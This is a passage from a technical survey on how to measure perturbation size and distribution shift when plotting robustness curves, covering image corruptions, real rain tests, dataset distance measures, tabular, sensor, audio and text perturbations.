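Calibration also shows which part of a curve describes real conditions. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Tan compared 192 effects (16 perturbations on 12 qualities, each at its most damaging level) with the change in score from reordering the questions. Only nine effects were larger, all at strengths beyond those in the real photographs. The model's scores for foggy streets got steadily worse as the fog thickened, but at realistic strengths, fog affected the score for a single photograph less than question order did.

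In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do well on simulated conditions also do well on real ones. The models divide street scenes into labelled regions. Their average performance on simulated corruptions correlated strongly with their performance on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs from real adverse conditions. The researchers conclude that simulated corruptions are suitable for evaluating robustness.

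The correlations for single corruptions are less consistent. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports that performance on ACDC correlated strongly with performance on simulated snow, but only weakly with performance on simulated fog and brightness. Part of the strong average correlation may arise because better models do better on any images. Even a perfect correlation would support only the ranking of the models, and wouldn't establish what density of real fog corresponds to level 3.

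### Rain on a test track

Testers can avoid simulated images by making rain with sprinklers and recording real objects through it. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, did this at the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with rain towers. Their SensorRainFall recordings contain 1,231 images of a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 m. They cover clear daylight and rain during the day, at night and under streetlights.

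The researchers report a controlled rain rate of 64 mm/h. Because they didn't vary it, they plotted detection quality against the distance to the object. Quality is the model's confidence multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, so a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 give 0.72. The detection distance is the farthest point at which quality exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. The table gives the average detection distance for the car over many pairs of quality and probability thresholds.

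| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 57.2 m | 3.8 m | 4.8 m |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 86.6 m | 29.6 m | 34.3 m |
| YOLOX | 73.1 m | 52.4 m | 23.8 m | 32.2 m |
| DyHead | 71.0 m | 66.0 m | 21.5 m | 37.1 m |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 42.6 m | 37.3 m | 34.3 m |

Distance is useful because engineers can compare it with a car's stopping distance, which is about 28 m at 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s². But distance doesn't measure rain, because a car twice as far away looks half as wide even in dry air. Only the difference between the clear and rainy curves shows the effect of rain. In daylight, rain shortened the detection distance by 7% for Grounding DINO and 45% for Deformable DETR. The test included no clear nights, so the effect of rain at night is unknown.

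The rain rate is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues give 64 mm/h in the main text but nominal rates of 20 and 40 mm/h in the supplement. The report they cite for the rate, Cowan and Stowe's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024), gives measured averages of 21 and 40 mm/h. Comparisons between detectors on the same images are still valid, but nobody can say with confidence which rain rate they apply to.

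Cowan and Stowe found that lidar range fell by about 1% for each additional mm/h of rain. This trend can't hold in much heavier rain, because it would reduce the range to zero at 100 mm/h. At 40 mm/h, two cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range, while a camera made for driver assistance lost only 20%. Cowan and Stowe suggest that this camera's specialised detection software may explain the difference.

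Plotting a detector's performance against rain rate requires measurements at several rates for each distance. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) recorded data at five rates from 20 to 100 mm/h and ten distances from 5 to 50 m in an indoor hall in Germany. They tested two detectors on a dummy pedestrian and found that confidence fell noticeably beyond 30 m. At 40 m, YOLO11 detected the dummy with a confidence of 0.51 at 80 mm/h but had no detection at 100 mm/h, while DETR's confidence was 0.87 at both rates. They discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5, so YOLO11's confidence may have fallen only slightly between the two rates.

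The hall had no wind or dust. *RainSense* instead provides recordings from natural rain, with a dummy at various distances and a laser instrument that continuously measured the rain rate. It contains 728 cases, 145 of them in clear weather. Natural rain includes effects that sprinklers may miss, but researchers cannot control its rate.

### Drop size, time of day and wet roads

Two showers with the same rain rate can affect an image differently. Suppose both bring 40 mm/h, one in drops 1 mm across and the other in drops 2 mm across. A large drop holds eight times as much water as a small one but blocks only four times as much light, so the same amount of water blocks twice as much light in small drops. Small drops also fall more slowly, at about 4 metres per second compared with 6.5, so more water is in the air at any moment. Together, these effects mean the shower with small drops blocks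 about three times as much light.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, in their *Proof of concept report* on testing vehicle sensors, call for measuring raindrop sizes as well as rain intensity. They also recommend measuring close to the sensor, because rain varies over short distances. This is difficult for a moving car, since the rain may change while the instrument is still averaging.

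Time of day can matter more than rain rate. In the recordings by Jiang and colleagues, Deformable DETR ranked first in detection distance on a clear day and last on a rainy night, while GLIP went from last to first. A single curve against rain rate that combined day and night recordings would hide this reversal.

The rain rate also omits water that has already fallen. Drops on the lens distort the picture, and a wet road reflects lights and cars. After a shower, the rate is zero but the road can stay wet for hours. On wet ground, Lambertenghi and colleagues' original steering network left the road in one of three runs and collided in another.

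## Distances between whole datasets

When a model has to work with a new sensor, season or place, the new images show different things from the old ones, so the tester has no original to compare each one with. The horizontal axis of the robustness curve therefore has to show the distance between the old and new collections, and each new collection gives one point on the curve.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance

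The simplest approach is to reduce every image to one number, such as its average brightness from 0 to 1, and compare how often each value occurs in the two collections. Let P(i) be the share of new images in brightness interval i, and Q(i) the share of old ones. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i)/Q(i)).

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the smallest average amount by which the old values would have to move to reproduce the new distribution. For a single quantity it equals the area between the two cumulative curves,

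W = ∫ |F_P(t) − F_Q(t)| dt,

where F(t) is the share of images with a brightness of at most t.

If both brightness distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by g, the KL divergence between them is g²/(2σ²) and the Wasserstein distance is g.

| Gap between means | Standard deviation | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
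| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Doubling the gap quadruples the divergence but only doubles the Wasserstein distance. Halving the standard deviation also quadruples the divergence, because the divergence measures the gap relative to the spread, while the Wasserstein distance measures it in units of brightness.

The KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison, so it isn't a distance in the mathematical sense. If 10% of the old images and 50% of the new ones show night scenes, KL(new‖old) is 0.51 and KL(old‖new) is 0.37. If the old collection has no night scenes at all, KL(new‖old) is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. A new sensor can easily produce values that the old one never did. Testers can replace the zero with a small share, but the result then depends on the share they choose. A share of 0.1% gives a divergence of 2.8, and 0.001% gives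 5.1.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each collection with the average of the two. However, it reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, as soon as the collections no longer overlap, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as they move farther apart.

### Distances computed on network features

Average brightness leaves out nearly everything in a picture, and raw pixel values aren't much better. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of statistical tests on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images at a time. When the new images contained adversarial perturbations, the best of three tests detected the change in only 7% of cases.

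Testers therefore often run both collections through a neural network and compare its internal outputs, or features. The Fréchet distance fits a normal distribution to each set of features, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂:

FD² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

The Fréchet distance (FD) is a form of Wasserstein distance between normal distributions fitted to the features of the two datasets (*Improving atomic force microscopy structure discovery via style-translation*, 2025). Published values are often FD² rather than FD. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) used the Fréchet distance to compare 29 collections of skin images and treated pairs with a distance near zero as likely copies or subsets of the same data. But the distance depends only on means and covariances, so a feature that takes only the values −1 and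 1, equally often, is at distance zero from a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) doesn't assume a normal distribution. It scores the similarity of two images with features x and y as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2h²)), then compares similarity within and between the collections:

MMD² = average k within the old + average k within the new − 2 · average k between them.

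The bandwidth h determines how close two images must be to count as similar. Many researchers set it to the median distance between images, computed separately for each pair of collections, so the MMD values for different pairs are not on quite the same scale.

### Estimation in many dimensions

Estimating a distribution gets much harder with more dimensions. Dividing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph into just two intervals gives 2^3072 combinations. Hardly any two photographs would have the same combination, so the estimated KL divergence would be infinite. The Fréchet distance needs less data, but with 2,048 features it still requires estimating a covariance matrix with about 2.1 million separate entries. With few images, two samples from the same collection can appear far apart. A tester can measure this effect by splitting the old collection at random and calculating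 the distance between the parts.

One shortcut is to compare each feature separately and average the distances, but this ignores how the features vary together. Suppose two features are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and are always equal in the old data and always opposite in the new. The average distance is then zero. Another shortcut is to reduce the number of dimensions first, as *Wireless Dataset Similarity* (2026) does for radio data, but this may discard the features that matter.

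### Whether the distance predicts the loss

Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (*Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, 2026) compared six collections of heart ultrasound images. They trained a separate network on each of five collections to outline the heart's left ventricle, and tested each network on the other collections. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines, from 0 to 1. They averaged each pair's scores in the two directions where both were available, then correlated the scores for the 15 pairs with five measures of the distance between collections. The table shows some of the strongest results.

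| Features | Measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed image statistics | Central moment discrepancy | −0.85 |
| Network trained to reconstruct images | Wasserstein, averaged over features | −0.83 |
| Network trained to outline the ventricle | Wasserstein, averaged over features | −0.94 |

(Central moment discrepancy adds up differences in means, variances and higher moments.)

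These correlations are high, but Elyasi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The 15 pairs come from only six collections, and the correlations for the two networks weakened substantially without the CAMUS collection. The researchers also tried five measures on eight sets of features, so the best result partly reflects selection.

Averaging the two directions of transfer hides a large difference. A network trained on CAMUS scored 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. A symmetric distance can't predict this difference because it gives the same number for both directions. The KL divergence gives a number for each direction, but the larger number doesn't necessarily go with the larger drop in score.

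In other fields, the correlation between dataset distance and loss of performance varies. *TabMF* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between distance and accuracy loss, but on only nine prediction tasks with tabular data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested neural networks that imitate climate models, using a distance based on average differences between and within datasets. This distance had a correlation with the increase in error of 0.57 for the northern mid-latitudes but only 0.21 for September to November.

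Distances predict accuracy best when the new datasets are altered versions of the original. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) reported a rank correlation of about −0.91 between Fréchet distance and accuracy across datasets derived from a common source. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether such a relationship also holds for natural changes. For a range of ImageNet networks, they fitted a line relating distance to accuracy loss under some simulated corruptions, then used it to predict accuracy on other data.

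On other simulated corruptions, accuracy predictions based on the Fréchet distance were off by 3.9 percentage points on average. On independently collected images, such as sketches and video frames, neither it nor MMD did better than taking a network's average confidence as its accuracy, which was off by 9.2 points. Predictions based on the drop in average confidence from the old data to the new were off by 5.0 points. A line fitted to noise and blur describes how much those changes reduce accuracy at a given distance, but a sketch at the same distance may be much harder or easier to classify.

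More recent models haven't removed the problem. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten ways of predicting accuracy on 29 datasets with 1,444 models. One method calculates the Wasserstein distance between a model's predicted classes on the new data and the true classes in the old data. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the models was 0.98 on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.58 on ImageNet-C, but −0.96 on Waterbirds, where the method ranked the models in nearly reverse order.

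The Waterbirds test set contains only waterbirds photographed on land, while the old data show mostly landbirds. Yu and colleagues suggest that models are overconfident on such groups because they have learned to rely on the background. The change in class shares probably contributes too. A model that correctly labels every image "waterbird" produces class shares far from those in the old data, so the method predicts low accuracy for it.

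A distance computed from a model's own outputs can help choose a model for one new dataset. But it is a poor shared axis for robustness curves, because the same dataset lies at a different distance for each model. Comparing two models' curves fairly requires measuring distance with the same set of features for both.

Testers can also measure the distance from each new input to the training data. *CaliPPer* (2026), which concerns models that predict molecular binding, sorts inputs by this distance, divides them into four to eight equal groups and plots performance for each, producing a curve from a single new dataset. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) uses such distances to flag images too unusual for a model's confidence to be trustworthy. Across 13 tasks, this reduced the error of accuracy estimates by a median of 27% compared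 with the best existing method.

### Equal distances with different losses

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give an exact formula that explains why distance and loss can come apart. Let r be the number of times more common a kind of example is in the new data than in the old, and let e be 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Provided the old data contain every kind of example found in the new,

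loss of accuracy = average of (r − 1) · e over the old data.

The formula omits examples that the model classifies correctly, however much their frequency changes, whereas a distance between the datasets includes every example. If a model classifies every day and dusk image correctly and every night image wrongly, for instance, only the night images enter the formula.

| Collection | Day | Dusk | Night | KL divergence from old | Accuracy |
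|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 90% |
| New A | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.045 | 80% |
| New B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.045 | 90% |

Both new collections have the same divergence, but accuracy falls only on A. A Wasserstein distance based on brightness would place A further away, because night is darker than dusk. That ordering happens to match this model's accuracy, but it would be wrong for a model that fails at dusk and works at night.

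Nguyen and colleagues also tested MMD as an alarm for harmful changes. On census records used to predict income, it raised the alarm almost every time, although accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the new data than on the old. The new data covered women, fewer of whom had high incomes, so a prediction of "low income" was correct more often. MMD raised the alarm just as readily on Waterbirds, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points. An alarm shows only that the distance exceeds ordinary sampling variation. The distances in the two cases may therefore differ, but neither alarm showed whether the change was harmful.

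The effect also depends on the task. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) moved a model from Sentinel-2 satellite images to images from another satellite, Kanyini. Cloud detection got much worse, while flood mapping improved slightly. The two tasks used different test images, but if the images had been identical, a distance that ignores the task would have been the same for both. This dependence on the task may be why Elyasi and colleagues found the highest correlation when they used features from the ventricle-outlining network.

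Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, make the measure depend on the model by searching for the smallest change to a dataset that raises the model's average loss to a chosen level. The search can alter examples, reweight them, or both. If a model has a 10% error rate and the chosen level is 20%, doubling the total weight of the misclassified examples is enough, and this change has a KL divergence of 0.044. With reweighting alone, every model with a 10% error rate gets this same result, so the method can distinguish between them only if it also alters examples or uses a loss that measures how wrong an answer is. The tester must also decide how heavily to count altering an example relative to reweighting it, much as a tester who combines rotation and shift must decide how to weigh degrees against pixels.

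### Measures chosen by experts

If testers know what differs between two collections, they can measure that difference directly. Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of specialised measure for changes to the real scene. For satellite images, testers could measure the difference in sun angle, season or ground resolution. *Deep Learning Meets Satellite Images* (2024) measures the difference in season in months. The months wrap around as rotation angles do, so December and January are one month apart.

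Such measures are easy to read, but steps of the same size can have different effects. When the sun rises from 30° to 60° above the horizon, the shadow of a 10 m building shrinks from 17 m to 6 m. When the sun rises another 30°, the shadow shrinks from 6 m to nothing.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested an expert measure, the depression angle, on radar images of 40 types of vehicle. The depression angle is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points. Shaya trained networks on images from one or more of four angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), always with 230 images per vehicle type, and tested them at the remaining angles.

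| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy | Range across conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57% | 36.7–72.5% |
| 30° | 39% | 29.7–47.4% |
| 45° | 26% | 22.4–29.7% |

Average accuracy falls steadily as the gap grows, but the ranges for 15° and 30° gaps overlap. Even with the same 15° gap, a network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored 42% at 60°. Reporting both the training and test angles would therefore be more informative than reporting the gap alone.

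The angle also misses any change that the expert didn't think to measure. In a separate test, Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes. It reached 97% accuracy on held-out images from those scenes, but only 23% on three cluttered scenes. A network given only the area around the vehicle, with the rest blacked out, scored 31% on the cluttered scenes, so the background was misleading the first network. A gap in degrees can't capture a change in background. A distance on network features might detect the change, but it wouldn't show whether the model relies on the background.

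Ground resolution has the same limitation. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025) found that making test images coarser tended to lower scores for all the models it examined. But *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a study of rooftop solar panel detection, separated the effects of resolution, location and acquisition conditions, such as image quality. Acquisition conditions reduced performance the most, so a curve plotted against resolution alone would not have shown the main cause of failure. Resolution had a smaller effect, and location had no detectable effect, although most of the places were close together.

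Some changes call for both kinds of measure. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) tested a system that controls traffic lights. It measured changes in how traffic was distributed across the signal phases using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. With the number of vehicles fixed, the share of traffic that got through fell as this distance grew. The share also fell when the number of vehicles moved above or below the roughly 4,000 used in training, even though the distribution stayed the same. The distance would be zero throughout that second test, so the tester also has to report the number of vehicles.

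## Tables, sensor readings, sound and text

All the values in a photograph have the same unit, so it makes sense to combine their differences in a single norm, but the columns of a table usually have different units. In a table of loan applicants, raising someone's income by $30 and raising their age by 30 years both have a Euclidean size of 30. If the table gave income in thousands of dollars, the same $30 change would have a size of 0.03.

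### Putting columns on a common scale

The simplest way to compare changes in columns with different units is to divide each change by the standard deviation of its column. If the standard deviations are $20,000 and 15 years, a change of $30 has a size of 0.0015 and a change of 30 years has a size of 2, whatever units the table uses. This method assumes that one standard deviation is an equally large change in every column. The result also depends on who is in the table. Among students whose ages have a standard deviation of 2 years, the same 30-year change has a size of 15.

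PiML's *Robustness*, a documentation page for a model-testing package, describes a test that adds Gaussian noise to each column, with a standard deviation λ times the column's own. PiML's developers warn that this can fail on columns of whole numbers, where it produces values such as 1.2, and on columns with a few very large values. Their example column contains 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Its standard deviation is 19, so noise with λ = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 1.9, which scrambles the seven lowest values but hardly affects the other three. If the last value were 500, the same λ would add almost eight times as much noise.

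The package can instead perturb quantiles, the positions of the values in sorted order. The last 3 in the column has a quantile of 0.7. Adding noise of 0.12 gives 0.82, which the software rounds to 0.8, the quantile of the first 40, so the 3 becomes 40. This method produces only values that occur in the data, and a single extreme value can't distort it. But it measures a change only by the share of rows passed, so going from 3 to 40 counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Ties also affect the result, because the same noise would leave the other two 3s unchanged.

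None of these methods considers how columns vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. For two columns with correlation ρ and changes of a and b standard deviations, this becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose age and years of work experience have a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. Raising age and lowering experience by one standard deviation each gives 3.16, because older people with little experience are rare. The scaled Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases.

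The Mahalanobis distance uses a single correlation for each pair of columns, so it can miss relationships that change across the table. If income rises with age and then falls after retirement, the correlation may be close to zero, and the distance will miss the pattern. When two columns nearly duplicate each other, even a small change can produce a large distance. With a correlation of 0.999, moving the two columns by a tenth of a standard deviation each in opposite directions gives a distance of 4.5.

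Researchers haven't agreed on a measure for tables. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) considers four properties of a change, including how many columns it affects and how well the altered row fits the distribution of the data. *TabularBench* (2024) uses the Euclidean norm, arguing that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes measuring what a change costs the person who makes it, and rejects similarity as the main criterion. Cost measures changes to all columns in the same unit and suits tests against fraud, but it has no clear meaning for typing errors or faulty records.

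### Categories and impossible rows

Many tables contain categories with no order, such as marital status. Coding single as 1, married as 2 and divorced as 3 makes single twice as far from divorced as from married, and a different numbering would change these distances. One-hot coding avoids this by giving each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Changing the category then always alters two values, so all categories are equally far apart. This may also be wrong, since a nurse's job resembles a doctor's more than a pilot's.

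Perturbation size can also be measured by how often categories change. PiML redraws each entry with probability p, choosing each category in proportion to how common it is. With shares of 30%, 30% and 40% and p = 0.3, it redraws 30% of the entries on average, but about a third of these get their old category back, so about 20% change.

A search designed for images can also produce table rows that couldn't exist. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, tested a network-intrusion detector that uses two numerical and two categorical columns. HopSkipJump, one such search, changed 81.8% of the detector's predictions but put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can hold only 0 or 1.

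Silva and colleagues combine a scaled Euclidean distance for numbers with a count of changed values for categories, and give less weight to rows whose distance exceeds a set limit. The limit in this test was about 4. HopSkipJump's rows had a median distance of 147, which gave them a weight of 0.0014 and cut the share of changed predictions to 0.12%.

The low figure doesn't show that the detector is robust. When the researchers converted the search's results to valid categories, 42.9% of predictions changed. A2PM, a method that respects the structure of tables, changed 89.2%. The detector's worst-case robustness score fell from 73 out of 100 with the original searches to 13 with the suitable ones.

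The limit is questionable. It allows 2 for each categorical column and adds the absolute medians of the scaled numerical columns, which here came to less than 0.1. Both of a row's categories can therefore change without reducing its weight. A column's median also depends on where its zero lies, not on how much its values vary.

These checks don't cover relationships between columns. An applicant aged 20 with 30 years of work experience has a valid value in each column, but the combination is impossible. The Mahalanobis distance can identify such a row as unusual, but it can't distinguish a rare row from an impossible one. The tester has to write down the rules that connect the columns, or recalculate the dependent columns after each change.

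### Delays in sensor readings

The Euclidean distance between two series of sensor readings ignores their order in time. Suppose a sensor records 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. If the readings arrive one step late, the series becomes 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, at a distance of 14.1 from the original. Setting the peak to 0 gives a distance of 10. By this measure, a short delay is a larger perturbation than the loss of the event. Similarly, a small shift of a striped image can be a larger perturbation than the loss of its stripes.

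Dynamic time warping allows for delays by matching readings in order, while letting one reading match several neighbours in the other series. It fills in a table of costs,

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min(D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)),

and the last entry is the cost of the best match. In the example, the delayed peak matches the original one and the zeros match zeros, so the cost is 0. Deleting the peak costs 10.

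In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) argue that dynamic time warping suits time series better than Euclidean distance. *TSFool* (2022) makes the related argument that a perturbed series can stay within a pixel-style norm limit and still belong to a different class from the original.

Warping does not give a distance in the mathematical sense, because two different series can be at distance zero and the triangle inequality can fail. It also does not penalize delays, although a late reading from a brake sensor may be dangerous. Testers can limit how far the matching may stretch, but to set that limit they have to know how much delay the application tolerates.

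### A common severity scale for sensor faults

Sensors also drift, freeze and lose data, and these faults have no shared unit. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, put eight faults on a scale from 0 (no fault) to 1 (the strongest tested). For each fault, a setting θ changes in a straight line between its two end values:

θ(s) = θ_min + s(θ_max − θ_min).

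| Fault | Setting | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Attenuation | Factor applied to deviations from the average | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Noise | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to the sensor's | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Spike | Height of a single jump, in standard deviations | 0 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Time stretching | Resampling factor | 1 | 3 | 5 |
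| Time compression | Resampling factor | 1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Stuck sensor | Share of the input period frozen | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Missing data | Share of the input period lost on all sensors | 0 | 25% | 50% |

This scale has a published formula that converts any point on it back to a setting, which the severity levels of ImageNet-C lack. For a temperature sensor with a standard deviation of 8°C, drift at severity 0.5 means an offset of 3°C. The scale allows fair comparisons between models under the same fault, and it expresses each sensor's drift relative to its normal variation.

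Like the ImageNet-C levels, the severity scale used by Windmann and colleagues doesn't make different faults equally severe. They based some of the scale's end values on reported faults and chose others for the benchmark, and they warn that faults with the same severity value may differ in physical size.

For every fault except missing data, the number of affected sensors also rises with severity, from one sensor to half of them, so the curve reflects both the strength of the fault and the number of sensors it affects. At severity 0.1, a fault affects one of 7 sensors (14%) in the benchmark's electricity transformer data but 44 of 862 (5%) in its road traffic data. When time compression leaves the signal short of readings, the software repeats the last one. These repeats fill 4% of the altered stretch at severity 0.25 and 86% at severity 1, where the fault is mostly a frozen sensor.

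The researchers tested seven forecasters on four datasets. They drew severities evenly from the scale, averaged the squared error for each of the eight faults and reported the highest average. The table gives some of the results for road traffic.

| Forecaster | Error without faults | Error under its worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |
| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 1.18 |
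| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |

PatchTST was the most accurate without faults, but ModernTCN had the lowest error under its worst fault. Repeating the previous day's values gave one of the lowest ratios, mainly because those forecasts were poor even without faults. Chronos-2, a pretrained model used without further training, had the highest ratio on both the traffic and the transformer data.

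Training methods helped only with some faults. Adversarial training lowered the average ratio on the air-quality and wind-turbine data, where noise was often the worst fault. It raised the average ratio on the traffic data, where missing or frozen readings were the worst faults, but training on other simulated faults lowered it.

The choice of severities also affected the ranking. When Windmann and colleagues drew mild faults more often, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the traffic data, with an error of 0.624 against 0.666.

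### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers usually measure noise in a sound recording by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log10(signal power / noise power).

Power is the average of the squared sample values. If speech has an RMS value of 0.10 and the noise has an RMS value of 0.02, the power ratio is 25 and the SNR is 14 dB. Doubling the noise's RMS value lowers the SNR to 8 dB. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. Like PSNR, SNR falls as the perturbation grows, so a robustness curve plotted against SNR needs that axis reversed.

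The SNR does not measure the noise's pitch, timing or content. A low hum leaves most speech frequencies clear, while a crowd of voices covers them and adds competing words. Timing can matter as much. If a slamming door fills 1% of a recording with an average SNR of 10 dB, the SNR during the slam is about −10 dB, and the rest of the speech is undisturbed.

*Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026) tested models that estimate the movements of a speaker's mouth from sound. At −5 dB, the best model scored about 8% higher with other noises than with babble.

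*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) estimated the difficulty of various noises with two programs that predict how people would rate sound quality. At 10 dB, the average difficulty scores were 90.5 for Gaussian noise, 65.8 for music and 52.3 for another person talking. Even at 20 dB, Gaussian noise scored higher (75.6) than another person talking at 0 dB (59.1).

These scores may not reflect how hard the recordings are to transcribe, because a second voice can sound clear and still cause a model to transcribe the wrong person's words. Shah and colleagues divide each model's errors by the difficulty score when they average over conditions. If the score is too low for recordings with a second voice, errors on those recordings get too much weight.

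The same kind of noise at a similar SNR can affect transcription very differently. A transcript's word error rate is the number of inserted, deleted and replaced words divided by the number of words spoken. In *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026), white noise at 10 to 15 dB raised this rate from 8% to 31% on recordings with echo. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise at 10 dB had little effect. The two tests used different models and recordings, so researchers who report a result in decibels need to describe both.

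### Edit distance and meaning

The count behind the word error rate is an edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Testers can also use it to measure changes to a model's input, but it is a poor guide to changes in meaning. Take the instruction "You should take the tablets with food":

| Changed sentence | Words edited | Meaning |
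|---|---|---|
| You should not take the tablets with food | 1 | Reversed |
| Swallow these pills while eating a meal | 7 | Nearly the same |

A threshold of two word edits would allow the reversal and exclude the paraphrase. A model that gave the same medical advice for the first two versions would look robust but be wrong.

A distance between meanings should put the paraphrase close to the original and the negated sentence far away. One way to approximate it is to have a neural network turn each sentence into a list of numbers and then compare the lists. The result depends on what the network has learned. A network that mainly captures the topic would place all three sentences close together, because all three are about taking medicine with food. How much a change in wording matters also depends on the task. Adding "not" changes the right answer to "May I take these with lunch?" but not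 to "Is this text about medicine?"

Testers can use the rules of a programming language to change code without changing what it does. Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, did this for a system that translates COBOL, an old business programming language, into Java. They renamed variables, changed capitalization and spacing, and removed comments. Renaming one variable throughout a long program can take hundreds of edits without affecting its function, while replacing a single ">" with "<" can reverse a decision.

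Whether an edit is harmless depends on the programming language. COBOL programmers can vary a line's indentation within certain limits, but in Python indentation determines which commands belong together. Ackerman and colleagues also distinguish changing variable names slightly from replacing the names with gibberish. They expect gibberish to do more harm, because descriptive names help a model infer the code's purpose. A tester could therefore plot errors against the share of variables renamed, with a separate curve for each kind of renaming.
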